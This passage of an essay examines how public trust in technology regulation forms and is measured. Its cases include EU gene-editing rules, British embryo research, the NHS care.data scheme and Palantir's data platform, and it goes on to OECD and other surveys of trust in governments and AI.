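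The EU has since relaxed part of its system. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation on plants made with "new genomic techniques", mainly gene editing, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*.

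The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants that count as equivalent to natural or conventionally bred ones. Once authorities have verified that equivalence, the plants are exempt from GM law. They will need no GMO label, according to GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted*. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. These still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a label, according to the European Commission's *New genomic techniques*. IP Helpdesk's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026) reports that member states may ban farmers from growing them. The European Commission is still preparing the detailed rules and took comments on them until 28 September 2026.

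The Commission justifies the change on the grounds that the old law dates from 2001, before these techniques existed, and that some of them produce plants much like those from ordinary breeding. This is a good answer for people who worried about safety, but a weaker one for the focus-group participants who wanted to know who benefits and whether they could choose, because shoppers who want to avoid category 1 plants will have no GMO label to go by.

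### Human embryo research in Britain

British embryo research has the opposite reputation, as a case where careful rules won acceptance for something many people found disturbing. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. IVF also meant that doctors had human embryos outside the body, and no law governed what they could do with them. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry.

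The Warnock report (1984) recommended that scientists study embryos only with a licence, and for no more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about day 15 the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that is the first sign of the body's layout. After this stage an embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee knew that development is continuous and that another stage might have been defensible. It wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and an inspector can check a limit set in days. Three of the sixteen members opposed all research on embryos.

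The argument continued after the report. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, which failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. In 1990 they voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research. The resulting Act made the 14-day rule law, with up to ten years in prison for breaking it. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo laboratories.

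MPs had Warnock's proposals before them at both votes, so the proposals alone cannot explain the change. The sociologist Michael Mulkay, in *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997), describes an energetic campaign by scientists and their supporters between the votes. The campaigners could also point to a new result, because a few days before the 1990 vote Alan Handyside and colleagues in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease. But scientists had set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985, so MPs had five years of supervised research to judge by. This fits the idea that good conduct earns trust.

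In February 2015 Parliament also approved mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use a donor's egg to replace faulty mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy, so that a mother does not pass on a serious disease. The Commons voted for it by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48, after several scientific reviews and a public consultation organised by the HFEA. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in July 2025.

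Those votes show that politicians had confidence in the system, but they do not measure public opinion. There is much less direct evidence of public trust in the HFEA than its reputation suggests. When the Department of Health consulted on its draft rules for mitochondrial donation in 2014, roughly 1,150 responses opposed them and 700 supported them. Ministers went ahead, which was reasonable because people who answer such consultations are no more typical of the public than those who went to the *GM Nation?* meetings. Yet *GM Nation?* became a famous sign of public distrust, while the 2014 consultation, which also drew a hostile response, is largely forgotten.

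The 14-day rule was also easy to keep. For its first 25 years it prohibited something scientists could not do, because until 2016 nobody had grown a human embryo in a laboratory for much longer than a week. That year teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In 2024 the HFEA proposed extending the limit to 28 days. The public's reaction to extending the limit now that it restricts research would be a much better test of trust than its long acceptance of the rule before then.

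The HFEA's record was not perfect either. In 2015 the senior family judge Sir James Munby heard the cases of parents whose clinics had mishandled the consent forms that make a partner a child's legal parent. The HFEA had asked clinics to check their records, and 51 of 109 had found anomalies. Munby described widespread incompetence and questioned whether the HFEA's regulation or powers were adequate. The HFEA kept its good reputation, perhaps because people cared more about other parts of its work or because few heard about these problems.

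The rules lasted and gave Parliament enough confidence to permit research that Germany, for example, banned. It is much less certain that they also earned the wider public's trust.

### care.data

The NHS already had the public's trust when it announced care.data, so this case is about an organisation losing trust it already had. The NHS planned to copy information from family doctors' records in England every month and combine it with hospital data for planning and research. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 made this lawful without patients' consent. The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped but your health data could still be shared* reports that the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, promised in April 2013 that patients could make two kinds of objection, one to stop their data leaving the surgery and the other to stop it leaving the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC),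 the public body that was to hold it.

*Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation* reports that NHS England sent a leaflet to 26.5 million households. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, point out that it could easily have been mistaken for junk mail. The leaflet described the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, although the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC) had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. It did not make clear who would get the data, and it included no opt-out form.

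Patients, doctors and campaigners objected within weeks. Kelsey, the official in charge, conceded in *NHS England acts in response to concerns about information sharing* that people needed more time to learn about the benefits and their right to object. NHS England halted the scheme on 18 February 2014, days before it was due to start, Pulse later recalled.

The public had some reason for suspicion. Newspapers were reporting that HSCIC's predecessor, the NHS Information Centre, had sold hospital data to insurers. Partridge (2014), in *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre*, confirmed lapses in the strict arrangements that should have protected people's data. The BMJ put the number of releases between 2005 and 2013 at 3,059. HSCIC (2014) accepted that the insurers' use of data had been a catalyst for public concern. In its *Review of data releases made by the NHS Information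 Centre* (2014), HSCIC promised to audit the organisations that received data, stop supplying data if it found a problem, and publish its decisions.

These reforms came too late for care.data. NHS England's *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) confirmed that, almost a year after the halt, the scheme had still not collected any patient data from family doctors. Meanwhile, HSCIC had failed to act on about 700,000 objections of the second kind, and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had to intervene. According to the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*, a July 2016 review by Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, recommended a simpler opt-out, and NHS England closed care.data in response.

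Carter and colleagues argue that England's care.data scheme had legal authority but lacked a "social licence", meaning society's acceptance of an activity beyond what the law requires. They say this was because people did not get the usual signs that a research project is trustworthy, the scheme disturbed the confidential relationship between patients and their doctors, and it was unclear that the public would benefit, since one of its six aims was economic growth. They contrast it with Scotland, where researchers worked within existing law and based their arrangements on discussions with the public. The explanation is plausible, but it was made after the event, and Scotland differed from England in other ways.

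The government introduced Caldicott's simpler opt-out in May 2018, and three years later it tried again to collect family doctors' records for planning and research. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, found that 1,339,862 people opted out in the month before the expected deadline, raising the share of the population who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%. Ministers postponed the collection indefinitely. The simpler opt-out had not reassured these people about the new scheme, but it let them express their distrust. A government looking only at the numbers could mistake these refusals for a failure of the opt-out.

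### The Federated Data Platform

The latest dispute concerns software that lets NHS organisations use data from separate systems together, for example to match patients on a waiting list with free operating theatres. In November 2023 NHS England gave the contract for this Federated Data Platform to a group led by Palantir, an American data analytics company. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that each hospital trust controls its own version and that the platform does not copy all the data into one central database. Critics doubt that Palantir's activities and values suit the NHS, and fear that the company will be hard to replace. NHS England and Palantir reply that the bidding was competitive, that the contract protects the NHS from becoming dependent on the company, and that the platform is improving services.

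In 2026 critics could complain about conduct as well as values. The National Data Guardian, now Nicola Byrne, is an independent official who advises on the use of patient data but cannot investigate or enforce anything. Her office had reviewed a document stating that only NHS staff with a legitimate need would see identifiable patient information. In June she announced that some outside contractors could also see this information, in a system linked to the platform, and that her office had not known. The health minister Preet Kaur Gill apologised to MPs for what she called a documentation error and said it had not affected the safeguards, according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026).

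Even if Gill was right, the mistake weakened the evidence outsiders had relied on. An adviser who cannot inspect a system has to trust the description she receives, so patients who took comfort from her involvement were trusting that description too.

Patients also have little power to refuse. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told an MP in a written answer that the national opt-out does not currently apply to the platform, mostly because the NHS uses the platform for people's own care. Patients can object under data protection law, but that is a separate process. Someone who uses the national opt-out to keep their records away from Palantir therefore withdraws the records from medical research but leaves them on the platform.

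Some people appear to be doing this. In August 2026 Gill's successor, James Frith, told a committee of MPs in a letter that he was worried about mistrust of Palantir and its effect on patients' willingness to share data. The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* reports his estimate of 60,000 extra opt-outs in four months. That is about 0.1% of England's population, and less than a twentieth of the number in that month in 2021. Frith blamed increased media interest rather than anything the programme had done, but the revelation about contractors also came in those four months.

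Polling also shows general support alongside specific distrust. In Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026), 89% of 1,279 people were comfortable with the use of their health data, though over half of these said it depended on the situation. The share confident that the NHS had strong protections fell from 58% in July 2025 to 52% in May 2026, before the apology. Only 35% supported the NHS working with Palantir.

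The same survey also asked about UK Biobank, a research project whose volunteers agreed to share their data. In 2026, news reports said its participants' data was on sale in China, which sounds worse than anything alleged about the platform. Yet the stories produced no visible wave of national opt-outs. Among people who had heard about Biobank, 29% said the coverage made them more likely to opt out, compared with 41% of those who had heard about Palantir. Understanding Patient Data suggests that people are more forgiving when they see public value and the organisation responds openly, but says the reason is unclear.

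These answers may be unreliable. Each group contained only a few hundred people, and 43% of those who had heard about the Biobank leak said the stories made them *more* supportive of using patient data. A leak is unlikely to have had this effect, so many of them were probably just giving their general opinion.

In November 2026 Frith told MPs that Palantir would keep the contract until 2029 and that the search for a replacement would begin in late 2027. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*) and did not say whether Palantir could bid again. Two parliamentary committees had wanted the contract to end earlier. Writing for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) complained in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have ended the deal but chose to continue it for two more years.

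### What differed between the cases

The cases differ in several ways that might have affected trust.

| Case | Purpose | Who visibly benefited | Enforcement that outsiders could see | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food | More efficient farming | Seed companies and farmers | Strict checks that usually ended in approval | None for mixed soya at first, then labels |
| Embryo research | Treating infertility and inherited disease | Patients and their children | Licences, inspections and criminal penalties | Nobody has to donate embryos or accept treatment |
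| care.data | Planning, research and economic growth | Unclear | Little before the scheme stopped | An opt-out that was poorly explained and partly ignored |
| Federated Data Platform | Running hospitals better | Patients, but also Palantir | Outside reviews, one based on a wrong description | No national opt-out, only a legal right to object |

Embryo research did best on all four features, but because they occurred together, we cannot tell from this case which of them mattered for trust. People may have accepted the research because they sympathised with infertile couples, and would have done so under a weaker regulator. Or the regulator may have been essential, and sympathy would not have lasted beyond the first scandal. Separating the two explanations would require a technology with sympathetic beneficiaries and weak enforcement, or one with strong enforcement and less sympathetic beneficiaries.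 The four features can be present or absent in sixteen combinations, and these cases cover only a few.

The outcomes are not comparable either. The evidence of failure for GM food is mostly about what people would eat, the evidence of success for embryo research is mostly about how MPs voted, and the evidence for patient data is about how many people opted out. Letting people refuse a technology makes comparison harder, because it can increase trust and reduce use at the same time. For example, a shopper who avoids a labelled GM product may be satisfied with the regulator who required the label.

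The technologies also affected different numbers of people. Everyone eats and almost everyone has medical records, but most people never have to decide anything about a laboratory embryo, and it is easier to accept rules for something that affects other people. Timing matters too. Parliament settled the main rules on embryos before the BSE announcement, while GM food arrived in its aftermath. But BSE cannot be the whole explanation, because MPs approved mitochondrial donation long after it. All three cases are well known because they turned out dramatically. The comparison leaves out technologies that had good rules and attracted no attention, which may be the most common kind.

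Narrower comparisons are more informative. The tomato purée and the soya were sold to the same British shoppers in the same year, and the Biobank and Palantir stories both concerned NHS patients. In both pairs, people reacted more favourably where they had a clearer choice, but the purée was also cheaper, and Biobank is a British research project while Palantir is an American company. Experiments that change one feature at a time, including those on public participation, can better separate these causes.

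## What do surveys show about why people trust institutions?

Sales, votes and opt-outs are indirect evidence of trust. Survey researchers ask people about it directly, and with a large sample they can also compare those who trust an institution with those who don't. The most detailed recent survey is by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), released with the results in June, announced that trust in national governments had stabilised after an earlier fall.

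### The OECD's trust survey

The survey covered 33 member countries and five candidate countries, mostly between September and November 2025. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), most people answered online, and the survey companies filled quotas so that each sample resembled the country's adult population. This is cheaper than choosing people at random, but it misses anyone who would never join an online panel. If people who distrust institutions are less willing to answer surveys, the results will overstate trust.

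In the OECD survey, people rated their trust in the national government from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). On average across participating member countries, 40% of people chose 6 to 10 (which the OECD counts as high or moderately high trust), 43% chose 0 to 4 (low or no trust) and 15% chose 5. Each country counts equally in these averages, regardless of population. People trusted the police (63%) and the courts (54%) more than the government, and political parties (26%) much less. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% of Americans trusted the federal government in a separate survey with the same question.

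O'Neill's objection to polls applies here, because the question does not specify what people would trust the government to do. The OECD defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will meet one's "expectation of positive behaviour", but people expect different things. Someone who expects a government only to pay pensions on time and someone who expects it to end poverty could give the same government very different scores.

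Small changes in wording can also affect survey results. In Japan, reported trust in the national government rose by 22 percentage points between 2021 and 2025. But the OECD had replaced the Japanese term for "central government" with one closer to "national administrative bodies", because many people had skipped the 2021 question or given a neutral answer. This makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from a change in attitudes.

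### The OECD's drivers of trust

The OECD groups the drivers of trust under five headings: reliability and responsiveness, which concern a government's competence, and integrity, openness and fairness, which concern its values. The list overlaps with those of Mayer and TIGTech, but the OECD measures each item in a large population. It mostly asks people how likely their government is to behave well in a given situation. For example, it asks whether the government would give in to a corporation that wanted a policy harmful to society.

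The table gives one example for each driver and adds a question about future generations, which the OECD treats separately. The last column comes from the full OECD (2026) report.

| Driver | What people judged | Share with a positive view | Difference in likelihood of trusting the national government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether it would regulate new technologies appropriately | 42% | None detected |
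| Responsiveness | Whether its decisions draw on the best evidence | 42% | 6.0 points |
| Integrity | Whether it would refuse a corporation's harmful demand | 32% | 1.5 points |
| Openness | Whether it would adopt opinions from a public consultation | 32% | 2.0 points |
| Fairness | Whether it would treat a benefits application fairly | About half | 1.0 point |
| Separate question | Whether it balances the interests of current and future generations | 34% | 4.2 points |

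The OECD's *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis* explains that the 6.0 points in the last column come from a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how the probability of trusting the government varies with many factors at once. The figure compares people whose answers about the government's use of evidence differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread around the average. It is therefore not the gap between people who think the government uses evidence and people who don't.

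Suppose answers to the evidence question have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the 0–10 scale. Ann answers 5 and Bob answers 7.5. They live in the same country, are the same age, have the same education and financial worries, feel the same way about the governing party, and give the same answers to the other 26 questions about how the government behaves. If Ann has a 40% chance of trusting the government, Bob would have about a 46% chance.

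Simple comparisons give much larger gaps than the regression. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), 69% of people who felt they had a say in what the government does trusted it, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. This gap is 47 points, while the regression estimate for the same question is 3.1 points. One reason is that the regression estimate is for a difference of one standard deviation, which is smaller than the difference between these two groups. Another is that people who feel they have a say also tend to think the government is fair, competent and honest, and the regression divides the association with trust among all these beliefs.

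When beliefs are closely related, a regression can divide the link with trust among them somewhat arbitrarily. According to the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), in countries where many people think the government uses evidence, many usually also think public services adapt to society's needs (the correlation is 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match). Yet in the regression, the belief about evidence has the strongest link with trust in the national government, and the belief about services has none. That doesn't mean people don't care whether services adapt.

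People who thought they could voice their opinions on local matters were 5.6 points more likely to trust local government, but 1.9 points less likely to trust the national government. The OECD says that negative results like this are generally small and typically not statistically significant, but this one is significant at the 1% level. It is more likely to be a by-product of holding so many related beliefs constant than evidence that giving people a say in local matters reduces their trust in the national government.

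The OECD acknowledges most of these problems. It warns that a statistically significant association does not show that a perception causes trust, and that trust probably affects perceptions too. The main model also leaves out 20 to 40% of the observations, because it drops everyone who rated their trust at 5 or did not answer all the questions it uses. The OECD reran the model with these people included and got largely similar results.

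### Technology regulation and government use of AI

The most surprising result for the governance of technology is that people who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately were no more likely to trust it than otherwise similar people. Good regulation could still earn trust, since national governments do many things and most people were thinking about other matters. For example, 52% named inflation among their country's three biggest problems. In the candidate countries, however, the same belief went with a 1.7-point higher likelihood of trust.

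The belief matters much more for attitudes to the government's own use of AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports how confident people were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. They were most confident about better-tailored services (43%) and lower costs (42%). Fewer were confident that agencies would keep humans in charge of critical decisions (37%), treat people fairly (35%), be open about how they use AI (34%) or protect personal information (32%). About 35% were not confident of any of the six. For each outcome, up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they did not know.

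People who expected the government to regulate new technologies well were confident, on average, of 0.75 more of the six outcomes than otherwise similar people who did not. No other view of how the government behaves was as strongly linked to confidence in the outcomes. This may be partly because the regulation question gives AI as its example of a new technology, so people who dislike AI may answer both that question and the one about outcomes negatively.

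People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but the pattern does not hold between countries. In Norway, 57% of people trust the national government, compared with 23% in Slovakia. Yet in both countries more than 40% have no confidence in any of the six outcomes, so even a government that people generally trust may still have to convince them about AI.

### Trust in risk regulators

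Trust in a national government is a poor guide to trust in a particular regulator, so psychologists have also studied trust in the regulation of specific risks. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, used a British survey on the government's handling of climate change, mobile-phone radiation, radioactive waste, GM food and genetic testing. People said how far they agreed with statements about the government's competence, care, fairness, openness and other qualities.

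Poortinga and Pidgeon then looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer in the same way, and found two. Statements about competence, care, fairness and openness formed one group, which they called general trust. This suggests that people don't judge a regulator's competence separately from its fairness. The second group covered scepticism about how the government makes policy, such as the suspicion that it distorts facts or listens too much to industry. The same two groups appeared for all five risks.

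The public may not distinguish between all the drivers of trust that experts list. Someone who knows little about how a regulator tests GM food cannot judge the regulator's competence and fairness separately, and may answer questions about both from a general impression. This is a problem for any survey that tries to rank the drivers.

General trust and scepticism could also vary separately. A person can think the regulator does a good job and still suspect that industry has too much influence over it. Poortinga and Pidgeon call this "critical trust" and suggest that it may often serve society better than uncritical acceptance. It resembles the watchful trust that Maggetti recommends. A poll with a single question about trust cannot distinguish critical trust from uncritical acceptance.

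Michael Siegrist and Timothy Earle separate two other reasons for relying on an organisation. They call it "trust" when you believe the organisation shares your values, and "confidence" when you rely on its past performance. A shopper might rely on the crop agency because it seems to care about the same things, or because there has been no food scandal in ten years. In a 2003 study of electromagnetic fields in Switzerland, Siegrist, Earle and Heinz Gutscher found that both trust and confidence helped to explain people's willingness to cooperate.

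Siegrist and Earle also argue, partly from experiments, that people interpret performance through their values. When the crop agency approves a plant after a clean trial, shoppers may see a careful decision or a favour to the industry, depending on whether they share the agency's values. If so, a survey question about competence partly measures whether people think the agency is on their side, and a good record would do least to persuade those who most doubt its motives.

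Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that people who trusted the authorities tended to see hazards as less risky, but mainly when they knew little about the hazard. Few people can judge the danger of an altered gene for themselves, as they can with cycling. People therefore depend most on trust when a technology is new, which is also when they have the least to base that trust on.

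Trust in regulators may not be what leads people to accept a technology. In 2005, Poortinga and Pidgeon used three British data sets to compare two explanations of why people who trust the regulators of GM food also tend to accept the food. The first was that trust leads to acceptance, and the second was that people's general feeling about GM food shapes both their acceptance of it and their opinion of the regulators. The data fitted the second explanation better. Someone who strongly dislikes GM food may think poorly of any agency that approves it, even if the agency has good scientists.

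### Who are people trusting when they trust AI?

Polls on AI measure trust in the technology, its developers and its regulators, and news stories often treat the results as interchangeable. The 46% figure in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues is for willingness to trust AI systems. YouGov asked a more specific question in December 2025, when it surveyed 1,287 American adults about trusting AI systems "to go beyond providing information and make decisions", a more demanding task than answering questions.

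Polls show that Americans have little trust in AI developers. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a national sample of adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. 3% said a lot, 21% said some, 29% said not so much and 45% said none at all. Ludwig's *Key finding* (2026), for the Pew Research Center, reports that few Americans are confident that the leaders of technology companies will act in the public's best interests. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans gave a net positive trust score only to themselves, their family and their friends. AI companies had a negative score, but so did news organisations.

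Trust in individual executives is also low. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC poll that asked about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella ranked highest of nine executives, with 35% saying they trusted him. For Alex Karp of Palantir, 81% chose "don't trust", though some of them may never have heard of him.

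British polls show a similar dislike of AI companies. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of them, though YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular. People can dislike a company and still trust it, as when a customer dislikes a bank but trusts it with a salary. They can also use a technology they have doubts about. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

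Two of YouGov's questions show how much wording can differ. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans to rate the leaders of major AI companies overall. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Britons whether companies could "control their models and prevent them from being used to hack confidential data". The British question is closer to what O'Neill wants because it names a task, but it covers only whether companies are able to do it, and someone might think they are able but unwilling. The American question, despite its wording, measures only how trustworthy the leaders seem to respondents.

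In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and in the median country 55% did. This is well above the OECD's 42%, but Pew's countries included India, where 89% trusted their country to regulate AI, and the OECD's scale has a neutral midpoint for people who are unsure. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people thought AI needed regulation and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate, though people who think the laws are inadequate may still trust the officials who enforce them.

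| Object of trust | Source and sample | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | Willingness to trust AI | 46% willing |
| Developers | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults | Trust in leaders of AI companies | 24% had some or a lot |
| Developers | CNBC, Americans aged 18 to 34 | Trust in nine executives to act responsibly on AI | 35% for the most trusted |
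| Regulators | Pew, 25 countries | Trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively | 55% in the median country |
| Regulators | OECD, 33 countries | Whether government would regulate new technologies appropriately | 42% thought it likely |

The table can't show that people trust regulators more than developers, because its samples and questions differ too much. A better comparison asks the same people both questions, as Pew did in an American survey published in April 2025. The results were almost the same, with 59% having little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly and 62% having little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among AI experts, whom Pew also surveyed, the figures were 55% and 53%. The experts' doubts are harder to attribute to ignorance, though many of them work for these companies or compete with them.

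Gillespie and colleagues found larger differences in an earlier survey of 17 countries, published in 2023. Between 76% and 82% of people were confident that universities, research institutions and defence organisations would develop, use and govern AI in the public's best interests. People were least confident in governments and commercial organisations. The armed forces presumably have plans for AI that would worry many people, so these answers may reflect people's general opinion of each institution more than their knowledge of its AI.

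Many Americans want outside checks on AI developers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, which is sensible if you don't trust the companies' leaders. In April 2025, 69% of Americans said in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. But somebody has to write and enforce the standards, and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, found widespread support for regulating AI but only low to middling trust in governments or technology companies to do it well.

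News stories sometimes cite polls about worry as evidence of distrust. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 Americans in August 2025, 71% said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. An honest and competent AI company could still cause unemployment, so people can have this worry without distrusting anyone.

### General mood and party loyalty

The OECD's method relates people's opinions of governments to their trust in them, so it can't show whether those governments are trustworthy. A regression on a survey of Bernard Madoff's clients in 2007, the year before his fraud was exposed, would probably have identified his apparent skill and honesty as strong drivers of trust.

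The opinions may also have a common cause. Someone who feels optimistic about the country may rate everything highly, including matters they have never thought about. This may have happened in South Korea. Between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, trust in the national government rose from 37% to 51%. The share of people who thought the government used evidence rose by 11 points, and the share who expected it to regulate new technologies well rose by 12. During those two years, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, the Constitutional Court removed him, and voters elected a president from a rival party.

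The new government may really have used evidence better, and the law on AI that parliament passed in December 2024 would be a good reason to expect more of technology regulation. But the new president had been in office for only a few months when the survey took place, which left little time to build a record. Relief at the change of government could have raised all three figures. The OECD calculates that changes in such perceptions account for at least 40% of the change in trust in most countries where trust moved a lot, but this calculation cannot distinguish a change in the government's conduct from a change in the public's mood.

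Party loyalty can have a similar effect. Across the OECD, 54% of people who supported a governing party trusted the national government, compared with 28% of those who did not. The gap shrinks to about ten percentage points after controlling for other characteristics and for people's perceptions of how the government behaves. This may understate the effect of loyalty, because supporters probably judge how the government uses evidence or treats corporations more favorably, and controlling for those perceptions removes that part of the effect.

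People who voted for a government unsurprisingly tend to trust it more, but they also tend to trust the civil service more. This is more worrying, because civil servants in most countries are supposed to serve every government impartially. In the 17 countries with comparable data, the OECD found that the gap in trust in the civil service between supporters and opponents of the government widened from 10 percentage points in 2021 to 15 in 2025. Trust among supporters hardly changed, while trust among opponents fell from 47% to 42%. Some governments may have politicised their civil services, which would give opponents a good reason for distrust. Opponents may also distrust officials who have done nothing differently, simply because they dislike the ministers.

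Trust in AI regulation also differs by party. In Pew's 2025 survey, conducted soon after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Both groups were judging the same country and laws, so at least some respondents based their answers on something other than these.

### Comparing trust with performance

To find out whether trust is well placed, researchers need a measure of how institutions perform that doesn't come from the people whose trust they are studying. The OECD describes perception surveys as a complement to such measures. Few studies combine the two, and most of those are about whole governments or everyday services.

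People seem to judge reasonably well what they can see. Gregg Van Ryzin, Stephen Immerwahr and Stan Altman (2008) compared New Yorkers' opinions of how clean their streets were with trained city inspectors' scores for the same areas, and the two broadly agreed. But the study was about satisfaction with a visible service, whereas shoppers cannot see whether the crop agency checked a plant for allergens.

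Corruption is harder to see, but education seems to help people judge it and adjust their trust accordingly. Armen Hakhverdian and Quinton Mayne (2012) studied trust in institutions in 21 European countries, using a corruption index based on assessments by experts and business people. Better-educated people trusted institutions more than less-educated people did in the cleaner countries, and less in the more corrupt ones.

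This result also changes how to interpret the common finding that trust rises with education. In the OECD's survey, people with higher education are 14 percentage points more likely to trust the national government than those with little education. The less educated might be less well informed, or governments might treat them worse. Each explanation calls for a different response, and reassurance would be the wrong one if they are right to be suspicious.

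*In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), by the Harvard political scientist Pippa Norris, compares survey answers from many countries with independent indicators of government performance. She finds that trust follows performance more closely in open societies, where a free press can report failures. In closed societies, many people express high trust in governments that don't deserve it. She calls this credulous trust, and treats cynical mistrust of good institutions as the opposite mistake. People in authoritarian states may also hide their opinions from pollsters out of caution, so surveys may overstate how credulous they are.

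These comparisons depend on the quality of the independent measure. A corruption index based on expert judgment is still a set of opinions, even if better informed, and a country's reputation may influence the experts. If the experts and the public read the same newspapers, some of their agreement will come from the press.

When trust and performance seem to diverge, as in Greece, it can be hard to decide who is right. The OECD praises the country's economic recovery, faster public services and strong anti-corruption strategy. The share of Greeks who expect the government to refuse a harmful corporate demand rose by five points between 2023 and 2025. Meanwhile, trust in the national government fell from 32% to 24%. The OECD suggests that trust may take time to catch up with better government, especially after a crisis as deep as the one that began in 2009.

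But Greeks had other evidence to consider. A train crash at Tempi in 2023 killed 57 people and led to huge protests in 2025 over rail safety and the investigation. Ministers resigned that June over a farm subsidy scandal. Shorter waits for pensions are good evidence that the government is competent at paying pensions, but very little evidence about whether the trains are safe, so someone could notice the government's progress and still trust it less after these events.

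A useful comparison between public trust in a technology regulator and its actual performance would have to concern a particular task. Researchers could ask shoppers how likely a crop agency was to catch a mislabelled allergen, then submit samples with known faults and count how many it caught. Shoppers' distrust on that task would be misplaced if most expected the agency to miss the faults and it caught 95% of them, as would their trust if most felt safe and it caught 40%.

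## Does trustworthy conduct lead to trust?

A survey can show that people who think a government is honest also tend to trust it, but not which opinion came first. Experiments can test this better by randomly assigning people to read different texts and then asking everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the texts.

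Many of these studies report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If *d* is 0.2, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group will score above a randomly chosen member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the text had no effect. Most effects on trust in an organisation are about this size or smaller.

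Experiments on trust are inherently limited because they mostly vary what people read about an organisation. They therefore test how people respond to evidence of trustworthiness rather than to trustworthiness itself. For example, if a crop agency's toxicologist quietly blocks a dangerous crop, shoppers don't see it.

### Admitting drawbacks

During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities had to decide how much to say about the vaccines' side effects. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on this question with more than 13,000 people in representative samples of Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague messages about a vaccine, while others read specific descriptions of its good or bad features.

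Openness about the vaccine's negative features made people less willing to have it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

The candid message therefore raised trust but lowered public acceptance of the vaccine, so officials would have judged its success differently depending on whether they polled trust or counted vaccinations. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen argues that the hesitancy is "reason-based", so authorities can still explain why the vaccine may be worth having. He also expects openness to preserve trust for later vaccinations and the next health crisis. That is plausible, but the experiments did not follow anyone into a later crisis, and people who turn down a good vaccine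 lose protection now.

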